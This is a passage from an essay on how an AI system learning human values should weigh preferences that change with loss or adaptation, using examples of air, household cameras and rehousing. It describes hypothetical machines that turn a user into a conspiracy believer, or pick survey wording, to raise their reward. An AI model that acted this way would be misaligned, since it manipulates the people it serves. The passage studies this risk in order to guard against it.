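This reply conflicts with a well-known theory of well-being, which Heathwood (2014) describes in *Desire-Fulfillment Theory*. In its simplest form, the theory holds that what is good in itself for people is getting what they want. Its defenders can still explain why air is good for the sleeper. She wants to see her children tomorrow, and she needs air tonight to do that. A learner can use the same reasoning without choosing between the theories. Nearly everything people are known to want requires them to be alive, so the learner doesn't need to find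 a separate weight on air.

Privacy is a harder case because someone can live a long and busy life under constant observation. A designer who says this is bad for a person who truly doesn't mind it needs a view about what makes a good life, and many people will reject that view. A machine that acted on it would also overrule people for their own good. The second reply is therefore strongest for things that almost any life requires.

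### People who stop missing what they lost

Suppose the lodger lives with the camera for three years and no longer minds it. The philosopher Jon Elster called preferences that adjust to the available options *adaptive preferences*, and illustrated them with the fable of the fox who decides that the grapes he can't reach are sour. In a related process that psychologists call *hedonic adaptation*, the pleasure or pain of a change fades as people get used to it. One can happen without the other, so the lodger might feel cheerful again but still want the camera gone.

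Adapting isn't always a bad sign. Slovic quotes the Talmud's description of a rich person as "one who is content with his portion," and suggests that people can manage their own preferences, for example by comparing a misfortune with worse ones. The family that bought candles and a camping stove after a blackout adapted usefully. But Kanwal and Tran (2026), in *Constructive Alignment*, cite feminist and critical race scholars who argue that unequal power shapes what people come to want. The lodger, for example, had good reason to stop wanting to leave because she couldn't afford to.

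She may be calm because she has learned that nobody watches the recordings, because she has given up, or because she has forgotten what it was like to be alone in a room. A learner could test this by switching the camera off for a month and then asking if she wants it back, with no penalty for either answer. If she says no, her calm was probably resignation. The month might change her taste, but she would at least know what it is like to live both with and without the camera.

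### Whose judgement counts

If a person's preferences change when she loses something, an AI learning her values has to decide whether to follow her judgement from before, during or after the loss. Carroll, Foote and colleagues (2024), in *AI Alignment with Changing and Influenceable Reward Functions*, compare eight ways of making this choice and find flaws in all of them. Some encourage the AI to influence people in ways they may not want, and others make it so cautious that it often does nothing.

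In one example, a machine can show conspiracy theories to a man called Bob. He hates the first one and scores it at −100, but it turns him into a believer, and he scores each later one at 100. If the machine counts his score at each moment, the total reaches 100 after three rounds and keeps rising, so the machine turns him into a believer whenever there are more than two rounds. Counting only his original judgement would prevent that. But if Bob had started as a believer, the same rule would make the machine show him conspiracy theories for ever, even if he would otherwise have grown out of them.

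A company that puts recording robots in people's homes is in the same position as this machine. If it tracks monthly complaints, the robots will look like a success even if people object in the first month and then stop caring for years.

People's views of a background interest are an imperfect guide to its value before, during and after its loss. Before the loss, they may have no idea what losing it would be like. During the loss, they notice it more than ever but may misjudge it, as when Americans rushed to buy insurance after floods that did little damage. Afterwards, they know what the loss is like, but they may have adapted to it, and some may have died.

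Machine-learning methods already give more weight to a person's preferences at some times than at others, usually without anyone having decided this. According to Kanwal and Tran, who draw on Carroll's analysis, inverse reinforcement learning prioritises the early preferences shown in demonstrations, while feedback learning prioritises later evaluations. Recommender systems prioritise whatever engages people immediately. Early demonstrations don't reveal a background interest, so a machine that relies on them isn't following the person's earlier judgement about it.

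Kanwal and Tran would accept a course of events only if the person, looking back from the end, doesn't reject it in favour of an available alternative. By itself, this rule would allow the camera once the lodger had given up, so they combine it with other limits, including limits on how far the machine may shift what people want. Carroll and colleagues consider a stricter rule, under which a machine may act only if the result is at least as good as doing nothing by every set of preferences the person could come to have. This rule would protect the air, since hardly anyone could come to prefer suffocation. But doing nothing always passes, and many useful changes would fail because the person could come to dislike them.

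### What a learner should do in each case

If people already give something a settled weight, the learner has to estimate that weight. Breathable air fits this case well. The evidence can come from other people's losses, from books or from careful questions, and all of it should agree. Even an estimate that is off by half will usually lead to the right action, because people value air far more than anything the machine could offer in return.

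If people form the preference when the question arises, there is no weight to estimate, but a learner can still try to predict how they will react. This is risky because the machine may also control the question. Suppose 70% of families will agree to move if a housing program asks about a bigger kitchen, but only 20% will if it asks about leaving their neighbours. A machine that can predict this and is rewarded for agreement will ask about the kitchen. Someone else should therefore choose the wording, or the machine should have to ask in several ways and treat a large gap between the answers as a sign that people haven't made up their minds and that the 70% reflects the wording more than the families' preferences.

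A third possibility is to protect people's chance to decide. This suits cases where the range is wide, or where the same person would judge differently before and after. A city unsure about robots that record could allow them in some buildings and not others, so that people can compare the two and move back. A housing agency could offer to rehouse neighbours together first, since families can move apart later more easily than they can reunite. But keeping both options open costs money and delays benefits, and a city can't easily run two power grids to give people a choice.

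To protect that chance, a machine needs to know what deciding requires, but not whether a weight existed beforehand. People can't decide anything if they can't breathe, and they can't decide freely if the owner of the camera can punish them for their answer. The machine therefore has reason to protect these two background interests even if it has found no evidence of how much anyone values them.
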